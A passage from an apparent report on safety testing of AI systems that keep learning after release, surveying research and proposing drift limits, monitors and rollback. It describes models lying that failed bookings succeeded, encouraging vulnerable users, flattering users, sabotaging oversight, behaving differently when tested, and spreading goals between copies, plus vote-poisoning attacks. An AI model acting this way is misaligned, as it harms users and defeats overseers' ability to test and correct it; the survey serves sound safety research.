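A coding assistant could receive this kind of narrow training by accident. Programmers often can't see the security flaws in code they accept, so an assistant that learned from accepted code would sometimes be rewarded for insecure code. But the original experiment used only flawed code, whereas a working assistant would learn from a mix of flawed and sound code.

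The tests closest to ordinary use gave milder results. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a model that exploited loopholes on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, though it deceived people more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

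Schreiber and Goldstein doubt that the effect is common. They trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code, ran each experiment twice, and counted a model as misaligned only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code. Only two models met this standard both times, and three more met it once. They did reproduce the original result in GPT-4o. The two open models that met the standard both times had more than 200 billion weights, so the models most like leading commercial products seem to be the most vulnerable.

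Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment came late in training, after the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the coding task. In five of the seven cases, stopping training early avoided it entirely while preserving at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

Stopping early is harder for a system that learns in use, because its training has no planned end. The most affected model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was still safe after eight training steps of 128 examples each, about 1,000 in total. A popular coding assistant could collect that many in minutes. It would rarely see 1,000 flawed examples in a row, though, so the main question is what happens when flawed examples are a small part of a large stream.

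### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80 per cent were harmless and 20 per cent were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but it gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea. For example, it behaved normally when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

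They also mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations, and tested the models with and without an instruction to answer in a format used in Python programs. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Ordinary questions | Same questions, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
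| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Models trained on data with only 5 per cent insecure code still showed some misalignment when the questions used the code format. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reported that further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but they measured this with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues used as many as 10,000 examples of helpful conversation for the further training and still found misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original training data.

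Dubiński and colleagues' models became misaligned only when a prompt resembled the bad part of the training data. The researchers knew what that part contained and could write suitable test questions. A developer whose model had learned from millions of users might not know which subject or format to test. The model could then pass the usual tests while giving misaligned answers to a group of customers whose work happened to resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but they expect bad examples in real training to be mixed with other data in a similar way.

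### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, a harmless case of a habit spreading beyond its source. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI noticed the changes in November 2025 while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. The increases didn't look alarming at first.

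Mentions of goblins increased again after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could then choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of those that mentioned goblins. To teach this style, OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for playful language. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

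OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on. But as creature words became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Some of the model's own answers had become examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit, and OpenAI found many of these words in the material used to train GPT-5.5. That model had started training before anyone found the cause, and although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data, and added an instruction to its coding product to suppress mentions of goblins.

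Pacchiardi and colleagues call this "propensity cross-contamination", in which changing one habit also changes another that seems unrelated. These changes happened during development, not through learning in use, and OpenAI could compare finished versions before and after. Even so, the company took until 2026 to find the cause of a habit as visible as using the word "goblin". A system that updated itself every few hours would leave less time to compare versions, and a more harmful habit might not involve a word that is so easy to search for.

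### Approval as the target

Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits because that protected its score. A general assistant that learns from ratings can raise its score more directly by pleasing the person giving the rating.

OpenAI saw a version of this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that the combination weakened the main reward that had been holding flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory feature also made flattery worse in some cases,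 though OpenAI found no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI had put the update through a full review, with standard tests of ability and behaviour, conversations between experts and the model, safety tests, and a trial with a small group of users. The standard test results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it had learned to please users. None of the tests measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

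The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

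This was a conventional update, with a finished checkpoint that received far more testing than a system updated every few hours could. It shows that user ratings can change a model in ways the developer did not expect and its tests did not cover.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest laboratory experiment to learning in use, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who approved or disapproved of its answers, and the researchers trained it on those reactions before the next round. The simulated users were AI models instructed to react as certain kinds of people might.

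Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.

At first, every simulated user was easy to exploit in this way, which isn't realistic, so the team made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed little or no change, because a test with typical users would find nothing wrong.

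Two obvious precautions had limited success. The team mixed safety examples into every round of training, up to 75 per cent of the data. The model's benchmark scores improved, but its behaviour in the therapy setting did not. The team also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about success and began to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

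The study's simulated users may reward bad advice more consistently than people would, and their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also call one setting, where users enjoyed the harmful things they tried, unrealistic. The finding about the 2 per cent depends much less on those assumptions, since it requires only that a few users reward bad advice and that something in their messages distinguishes them from other users. The researchers saw similar changes in larger models, with up to 27 billion weights. They expect separate adapters for individual users to make the problem worse, because each adapter would learn from one person's approval alone.

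### Knowledge that the developer left out

A model can also become more dangerous by learning more, even if it refuses as often as before. In another of Barez's examples, CodeBot works with security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons, and it gradually gets better at exploiting them. The earlier test of its hacking ability then understates what it can do. Clymer and colleagues feared the same problem when they imagined a system learning about biological weapons from conversations with professors.

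Learning in use is especially a problem for developers who filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, because the filter controls only what the model reads before release. Google's sleep experiments, in which models learned two languages missing from their original training, suggest that a model can pick up the filtered material later. But the researchers supplied proper teaching material, and a conversation with a customer would usually contain much less.

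A provider of customer fine-tuning receives the whole training set before training begins, so it can check all the examples together for dangerous material. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that the operator of a model that learns in use could not do this, because the material would arrive piece by piece. The post also raises the possibility that a model could learn about its developer's monitoring from documents it encounters in its work.

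Filtering training data and testing fine-tuned copies would still have some value. Filtering might shape the model's character early in training, even if the model later learned what the filter removed. If a copy that testers fine-tuned on a dangerous task still fails it, a few conversations on the subject are unlikely to make the released model succeed. That test result becomes less reassuring over time, as the released model learns from far more material than the testers used.

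### Attackers who steer the learning

A user who tricks a frozen model affects only their own sessions, but a user of a model that learns from its users may be able to change it for everyone. *FDI* (2024), an early study, showed that malicious users could interfere with coding assistants through the feedback these products collect. Earlier research had mostly looked at attackers who planted bad code in public repositories, where model developers might gather it for training.

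In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user with no special access could alter a language model trained on user preferences just by writing prompts and voting answers up or down. Because a model's answers vary at random, the attacker could upvote the unusual ones that suited the purpose. Depending on the attacker's aim, training on those votes made the model adopt false facts, become more likely to write insecure code, or repeat invented financial news. The changes lasted and affected other users. This result suggests that preference training, which developers had tended to think of as adjusting a model's style, can also change what the model treats as true.

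It is unclear how well such an attack would work on a major service. A company that collects millions of votes can limit the influence of any one account, and it may not train on individual votes at all. But the votes break no rules, so a filter that looks for forbidden content would probably miss them. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons, each of which moves a model slightly closer to answering questions it should refuse. Real lessons could have the same effect. The next user would be affected the same way in either case, but the developer would need to know which had happened in order to stop it.

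Pooled learning exposes every user to such an attack, but it also dilutes each attacker's influence. The dilution is probably weaker when few honest users discuss the same subject, since few of them would contradict a false claim about, for example, an obscure company.

### Goals that change or spread

A learning system might also change what it is trying to achieve. Nobody has yet observed this in a model that learns in use, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a three-part argument that it could happen.

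A system that learns on the job shifts toward whatever behavior does well at that job. People can change in the same way. Professionals paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. The post cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. The researchers did not set out to teach deception, but the task rewarded something close to it.

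A model's values could also change through reflection. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term value systematization for the process of coming to see one's various values as examples of a simpler, broader value. A person might start with common-sense morality and end up as a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare. A model might do the same if its instructions conflicted, for example if being helpful required it to be less than honest, or if it met a situation its developers had not foreseen. Developers sometimes encourage models to reflect. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them. A system that learns in use could keep its conclusions and act on them later.

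According to the post, other researchers disagree about how likely this is. A model can think hard about how to do a task without questioning whether the task is worth doing, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. The post's counterargument is that planning often involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worthwhile, and a system used to asking this might eventually ask it about its main goals. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often a model would question its main goals or whether its conclusions would be harmful. Some reflection would presumably improve a model's values.

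Copies of a frozen model can influence each other only indirectly. For example, there are reports of chatbots that adopt a mystical persona and persuade users to bring it up in other chats and post instructions online for recreating it. Copies that shared a memory or a weight update could pass on such a persona without users' help. Alex Mallen argues that a goal of gaining long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because a copy with that goal has a reason to pass it on. If such a goal arose in one copy, it could reach the others through the shared memory or update before the developer noticed it.

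A disadvantage of memory-based learning is that it makes it easier for an agent to copy itself. An agent whose character is stored in a few text files can start a new agent with copies of them, while an agent changed through its weights would have to copy the weights, which are large and usually well guarded. But a person can read the files and see that something has gone wrong. According to the post, unreadable memories shared among many copies are the greater danger.

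### Tests that become training data

A developer could respond by continuing to test the system after release. Barez points out that the system would then learn from the tests too. If it received good scores for answering testers cautiously, it would learn to do that. It might also learn to recognize testers, whose questions are often formal and systematic and may include phrases that ordinary customers don't use. The system could end up behaving carefully in tests but carelessly in ordinary use, without any intention to deceive.

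There is evidence that models can draw such distinctions. The models trained by Williams and colleagues distinguished vulnerable users from others using a few details, and those trained by Dubiński and colleagues behaved differently when a question mentioned fishing. Cassano has also remarked that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment. However, no one has shown a system learning to recognise its testers by being tested after release.

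To keep the system from learning from the tests themselves, the developer can run them on a copy and delete it afterwards, or switch off learning for those conversations. But the system would still learn from its use by the public, and people post accounts of safety tests and sample questions online. If the system reads these while working, it can learn about the tests without having taken one.

Testing a copy also means reproducing the system's history. Testers can use automated tools to run a frozen model through thousands of invented scenarios, each starting from the same state. A system that has worked for a company for six months reflects a long chain of events in which one decision led to the next. Testers could fill an invented memory with the same amount of text, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* doubts that they could easily give it the same kind of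 history. They could copy the real memory or weights instead, but that would give them the company's private information, and they would have to repeat this for every customer whose system had learned something different.

Outside researchers who test an AI product through an ordinary account usually can't copy the system or switch off its learning. The system can learn from their questions as it does from other users'. If they repeat a test a month later and the score improves, the system may have become safer, or it may have learned from their first attempt.

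## Testing and limiting a system that keeps learning

A developer that updates a model several times a day can't repeat a full safety assessment for every version. In an invented example, CodeBot gets a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, and a full assessment takes 14 days. Fourteen days is 336 hours, so the developer would ship 67 more versions before the testers finished assessing the first. To assess every version, it would have to run about 67 assessments at once.

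### One small change, 48 times over

The developer in this illustration therefore runs a quicker test on each checkpoint. It sends CodeBot 1,000 harmful requests and counts how many CodeBot complies with. The version that went through the full assessment complied with 2 per cent. Suppose each update then raises the true rate by 0.2 percentage points. After 48 checkpoints, or ten days, CodeBot complies with 11.6 per cent of harmful requests.

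Whether the test reveals this depends on which version the developer compares each checkpoint with. Two runs of a test differ somewhat by chance, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error. For two versions with true rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on n requests, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With rates of 2 and 2.2 per cent and 1,000 requests to each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.64 percentage points. By convention, testers treat a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, here about 1.3 points. A single update adds only 0.2 points. The table gives the expected difference, in standard errors, from the previous version and from the version that went through the full assessment.

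| Checkpoint | Hours since release | Harmful compliance | Difference from previous version | Difference from original version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 35 | 3.4% | 0.25 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 60 | 4.4% | 0.22 | 3.06 |
| 48 | 240 | 11.6% | 0.14 | 8.69 |

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one misses the change about 96 per cent of the time. Over ten days this test would raise about two alarms, but it would raise about one by chance even if the model hadn't changed, so staff would have little reason to investigate. Comparing each checkpoint with the original version has an even chance of catching the change at the seventh checkpoint, 35 hours after release, and about an 86 per cent chance at the twelfth.

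Real drift would be harder to catch than the drift in this illustration, where a behaviour that the developer already tests becomes steadily more common. A real system might change suddenly or in a way that none of the 1,000 requests covers.

### Which version to compare with

Statisticians who work on drug trials call this problem bio-creep. If regulators only require evidence that each new drug is not much worse than the last one approved, a series of approvals can gradually lower the standard. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same process for medical software that its maker keeps updating.

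Under their rule, an update was acceptable if no measure of accuracy fell by more than five points and at least one improved. In one simulation, each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching roles each time. One of their real examples, a program that detects blocked blood vessels in brain scans, found 87 per cent of blockages and correctly cleared 89 per cent of healthy scans. If its updates followed that pattern, each would be acceptable compared with the one before, but after 16 updates both figures would have fallen by 10 points, to 77 and 79 per cent.

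Comparing every update with the first version keeps small losses from adding up to performance far below that version's, but it also lets improved software lose everything it has gained. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing only with the first version did about as badly as approving everything, while comparing with the last approved version gave the best average accuracy.

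The recommended policies require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Each test has a small chance of passing a bad update, so a company that submits hundreds will get some through by luck. The policies therefore also make each test use up part of a fixed error allowance, which the company recovers after a set period or, in one version, by proving a real improvement. In the simulations, the policies controlled bio-creep without blocking many good updates.

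Medical software is an easier case than a general assistant, because it has a few agreed measures and, usually, a diagnosis to check against. The simulations also mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same over time. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests a method that suits a wider range of systems. Developers test each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions, then estimate

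D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A high D isn't necessarily bad, but it identifies the requests that somebody should look at. D can't detect a change in the content of an answer, so if CodeBot starts to write insecure code where it used to write secure code, D stays the same. As defined, it also compares consecutive versions, although a developer could calculate it against the original version too.

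### How small a change a test can detect

A test that finds no drift may be too coarse to detect it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how coarse such tests are. He fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested them on questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. He asked each model every question twice to measure noise, since the model itself did not change between runs.

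Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test would catch 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this minimum was about 3 points for the model that answered most consistently and up to 11 points for the others. With a standard set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so asking more questions would help more than using a better AI judge to score the answers.

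Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. In the CodeBot illustration, a test with 1,000 requests per version can reliably detect a change of about 1.75 points between two versions that comply at about the starting rate. Detecting the 0.2 points that a single update adds would take about 80,000 requests per version.

A drift test can also miss drift because of the setting in which the model is tested. One of the models Kaplan tested, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, and with reasoning switched on, it declined extra resources and power about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights declined 30 points less often. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money,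 so a learning system could pass its tests in one setting and misbehave in another. Kaplan's models had only eight or nine billion weights, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift as effectively in larger ones.

### Limits on drift

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests drift bounds, which would require a released model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new assessment. The bounds would show when the original test results no longer applied, which no developer now reports.

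Pausing for assessment reduces the time a model can spend learning. If CodeBot's developer set the limit at two points of extra harmful compliance, CodeBot would reach it at the tenth checkpoint, after 50 hours. If learning then stopped for a 14-day assessment, the model would learn for 50 hours in every 386, or about 13 per cent of the time. The developer could shorten the assessment or loosen the limit, but either would weaken the guarantee.

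Somebody also has to decide what to measure. The distance between two sets of weights is cheap to calculate, but a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* instead defines drift by how well the model's safety holds up when its weights are nudged in several directions, and requires that

drift ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance, while the model learns each new task. Checking this throughout training proved too expensive. The paper therefore asks which training examples speed up the drift, and favours those that call for moderate corrections to the weights. Models trained on these examples kept a safe region about as wide as the original's. This replaces a measured limit with a rule of thumb about training data, and the experiments used a sequence of prepared tasks, not live customers.

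Even a cheap test becomes impractical if every customer's model learns separately. In her keynote, Chan asked her audience to imagine that each Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. In her other scenario, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about them. She said the difficulty of testing depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large each update is.

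Besides classifiers that run during use, Chan suggested that metamorphic testing might still work. This method checks that a system treats equivalent cases alike, without requiring testers to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws change. A test of CodeBot might check that it refuses a request for malware whether the user writes in English or German. When she spoke, nobody had applied this method to models that keep learning.

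### Testing the path instead of the version

Pacchiardi and colleagues start from the view that nobody can test every version of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose studying the paths such systems take as they learn. Before release, testers would map the behaviours that a system could develop and estimate how likely each one is. After release, they would forecast how a particular copy will change.

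First, testers would build a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a controlled setting in which many copies of a system learn through long simulated histories. Testers could write the histories themselves, including hostile ones, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, they would pause learning to run the usual tests.

For CodeBot, testers might run 500 copies through six simulated months each, with a different mix of customers for every copy. They would learn how often and how quickly ordinary use weakens refusals, and which customers are involved. But they would have to simulate 250 years of work and test every copy many times along the way. The results would also depend on how realistic the simulated customers were. Jackson and colleagues train Composer on real customers partly because people are hard to simulate.

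Researchers have already built parts of such a sandbox. Al-Tawaha and colleagues repeatedly tested an agent with a growing memory, and Williams and colleagues ran rounds of training on simulated users. Neither group tried to map everything its system could become.

In the second step, developers would use the sandbox results to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts a system's behaviour from its current state and likely next inputs. Each simulated history supplies training examples that combine the state at one moment, what happened next, and what the tests then measured. A useful monitor would also report its uncertainty and flag any history that looked like an attempt at manipulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to an early example by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a session.

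*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that forecasts safety violations during a single task. It models the task as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and treats a violation as a state that the agent can't leave. If the chance of a violation were 3 per cent at every step, the chance within the next five steps would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent, but a check on each separate action would probably approve all five.

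Every agent in the *SafetyDrift* experiments eventually committed a violation when left unsupervised. This is less alarming than it sounds, because in a chain of this kind a violation is certain in the long run if it is always possible and nothing else ends the task. The study's forecast of when a violation will happen is more useful. It found that only some kinds of task have a sharp point of no return. But the forecast covers the next few steps of a task, not the next few months of learning.

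### Small differences that grow

Predictive monitors work only if similar systems with similar experiences go on to behave similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may be false. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail even when the forecaster knows the governing equations.

Suppose that the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubles every 100 interactions. Copies that start out differing by one part in a million would then differ completely after about 2,000 interactions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 1,000 interactions.

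*Chaos in reason* (2026) found this kind of sensitivity when models reason in text. A model started from two slightly different points chose the same tokens at first, and its internal states drew closer together. Once a single token differed, the two lines of reasoning separated quickly. Because text changes in whole tokens, the study couldn't reliably estimate an overall rate at which differences grow. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), if that rate is Λ per token, an early error of size δ grows to about δe^(ΛK) after K tokens. The paper adds that nobody has measured Λ for language models.

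Models' text can diverge without their behaviour diverging. Similarly, the average temperature for a month next year is fairly predictable, though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day. *Drift No More?* (2025) followed models through repeated rewriting and a benchmark of multi-turn tasks, and found that their drift from their goals levelled off. Reminding a model of its goal lowered the level at which its drift settled. Forecasting that level would be enough for many safety purposes. But models can also settle into bad behaviour, as in the long adversarial conversations where their replies stayed unsafe after the user's messages had become milder.

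Both kinds of evidence come from single sessions, so they don't establish whether months of stored notes or weight updates would make a system's behaviour diverge or settle. Testers can also prove that a system is sensitive to its history by finding one pair of histories that diverge, but they can't rule this out however many well-behaved histories they observe.

### More than one place to end up

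A learning system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. All starting points within one region lead to the same attractor, so sandbox tests that start only in that region will miss the others.

Conversations between models settle into patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), copies of the same model talked to each other. The conversations began alike whichever model took part, but each model then moved towards its own characteristic region, across different topics and roles. This is partly reassuring, since sandbox testing would soon reveal a region to which a model keeps returning, but it could miss a dangerous region that the same system reaches only rarely.

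If one history in 1,000 led CodeBot to a harmful pattern, a test of 500 simulated histories would miss it about 61 per cent of the time. With a million separately learning copies in use, about 1,000 would develop it. An attacker could deliberately search for a history that produces the pattern, so the risk would be higher than ordinary use suggests. Users could also keep a system in a harmful pattern by rewarding the harmful behaviour.

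Testers can check whether a harmless pattern is as stable as it looks by trying to disrupt it. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) ran models in loops, with each output shaping the next input, then inserted text to see whether the loop would permanently leave its current pattern. The paper warns that a pattern may look stable only because of the prompt's wording or the particular runs sampled.

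Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that both obstacles may be serious but regard them as questions to settle by experiment. They suggest designing learning systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies closer together whenever they have the same experience:

distance after the update ≤ c × distance before it, with c less than 1.

If c were 0.9, two copies that then had 50 identical experiences would keep only about half a per cent of their original difference. Small errors would die out, and a single stream of experience couldn't lead to two different results. But the rule also makes a system forget. If two copies differ only because one learned a lesson early on, the rule gradually removes that lesson unless later experience repeats it. Customers with different experiences could also still end up with different systems.

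They also suggest gated adaptation, which stops a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and circuit-breakers, which pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track where the system is heading. A developer could also change what drives the learning. A system that seeks novelty would explore more and be harder to predict, while one that avoids surprise would be steadier but might get stuck. These proposals are not backed by experiments, and a developer that preferred a faster-learning design could ignore them all.

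### Logs and rollback

Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned after release. If something went wrong, these logs would help investigators work out whether the cause was the original training, later learning or both.

Logs work best when the learning consists of stored notes. *DriftGuard* (2026) traces a change in an agent's behaviour to a particular memory. To prepare the monitor, its developers repeat an agent's past decisions, change one retrieved memory each time, and record the effect. This takes many extra runs for each decision, but they do them in advance. The monitor would miss cases where no single memory is the cause, such as the severance offer that combined two authorised emails.

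Nobody can yet do the same reliably for weights. Each of Composer's updates mixes the effects of billions of tokens. A log of that training would also contain customers' private code. When ChatGPT began to mention goblins, OpenAI took months to trace the cause, even though it had records of the training.

Rollback is the best-tested remedy, and OpenAI used it to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o. It requires storing earlier versions, discards anything useful learned since, and depends on knowing when the trouble began. If CodeBot's developer detected the drift at the seventh checkpoint and went back one version, compliance with harmful requests would fall only from 3.4 to 3.2 per cent. To undo the drift, the developer would have to return to the original version and lose all 35 hours of learning. Rollback also can't undo harm that the system's answers have already done.

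### Keeping part of the model fixed

A developer could try to put safety behaviour in a part of the model that never changes and confine learning to another part. Barez calls this compartmentalisation. Chan made a similar suggestion based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's description of beliefs as a web, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while the rules of logic near the centre are much harder to change. Similarly, a model might have a core module that never changes, or be trained with a method that protects its most important weights.

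If separating a frozen core from the part that learns worked, testers would have to assess the core only once, though the system would lose some ability to learn. But the learning part can still override an unchanged core. Kaplan changed his models only through low-rank adapters, and these alone cut the rate at which one model declined extra resources and power by 43 points. A separate core would protect behaviour only if it had the final say over what the system does, as a fixed output filter does. Such filters catch clearly harmful text, but they may miss a new ability or habit that their builders didn't anticipate.

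A developer could also have the learning version write short notes of advice, which the frozen, tested version would use to produce each answer. People could read the notes, and each answer would come from the weights that the testers examined. The answers might be worse, since the learned skill would have to fit into the notes.

### Repeating the safety training

If each round of learning weakens a model's refusals, a developer could follow each round with safety training, so that safety training is again the last change before release. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals after fine-tuning as a form of catastrophic forgetting and applies methods designed to preserve older skills.

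*TRACE* (2026) takes a cheaper route. The provider prepares a safety patch in advance and applies it to each customer's model after fine-tuning. Some of the rival methods it tests simply add the patch to the weights, so that

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + λs,

where s is the patch and λ sets its strength. Others remove the parts of the customer's update that seem to affect safety. The experiments are demanding, with simulated malicious customers who train on between 100 and 1,000 harmful examples, but each model gets one fine-tuning job and one repair. A product that learned all the time would need a repair after every update, and too strong a patch could erase what the customer had paid for.

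Repeated training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Williams and colleagues had a similar result when they mixed safety examples into training.

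### Checks inside the model

Barez would also check after each update whether the parts of a model that produce refusals still exist. If researchers knew of, say, 50 internal features responsible for refusing harmful requests, a program could check those 50 instead of searching the enormous range of possible prompts. This check might also detect damage before it affected any answers. The tools for this don't exist yet.

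*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a simpler method, which measures how far a model moves during fine-tuning along seven directions in its internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. According to Kaplan, the method separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on held-out data. But it gave little early warning, because it detected drift at about the same time the model's answers became measurably worse.

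When Kaplan applied the same method to his reasoning model, the internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful data grew, while the answers stayed normal until 90 per cent of the data was harmful. The readings would therefore have revealed a change that the usual test missed. But training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. A developer that saw the reading move would know that the model had changed, but not whether the change was bad. To find out, it would have to train a second copy on harmless data for comparison, which a product learning from a mixed stream of users doesn't have. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have, and its developers haven't tested it on reinforcement learning, the training method Cursor uses.

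### Learning as a way to fix faults

A system that keeps learning could also be safer than a frozen one, because its developer can correct a fault as soon as somebody finds it. Jackson and colleagues make this case for Composer, where customer complaints expose tricks that a simulated benchmark would reward. If a fault harmed 100 people a day, a correction within five hours would limit the harm to about 21 people, while a new version that needed a 14-day assessment would arrive after 1,400 had been harmed.

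Continued learning seems to help most against attackers, who keep inventing ways round a model's refusals. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two AI models, in which an attacker looked for new ways to get harmful answers, starting from ideas in published research, and a defender learned to resist them. In the first round, the attacker succeeded 73 per cent of the time against one model that researchers had already hardened, and 57 per cent against another. Until its next release, a frozen model would stay open to any method that worked.

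Chan offered a more general reason for optimism. If researchers solved continual learning properly, a model could learn new things without losing what it had already learned, including its safety training. That would prevent accidental forgetting, but the model could still learn to give way to users who object to refusals, and the method would preserve that lesson too.

Developers can also correct a model faster without letting it learn from its users. They can train attacker and defender against each other in a laboratory, then test the resulting checkpoint and freeze it. Meanwhile, they can block a known attack with a filter or a changed instruction, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Learning from users mainly helps with faults that only users can reveal, and even then developers can collect user reports and decide what to train on.

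## Rules for products that change after approval

Most AI rules tie an assessment to a particular product, so a developer that keeps changing a product has to know when it counts as a new one. Medical device regulators have dealt with this question the longest. Newer laws on AI models and the safety policies of the largest AI companies also address it, but in less detail.

To compare the rules, suppose a developer retrains a model on its users' work every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, and so releases about 1,750 versions a year. Hospitals use the model to look for lung disease in scans, employers use it to rank job applicants, and programmers use it to write code.

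### Locked and adaptive medical software

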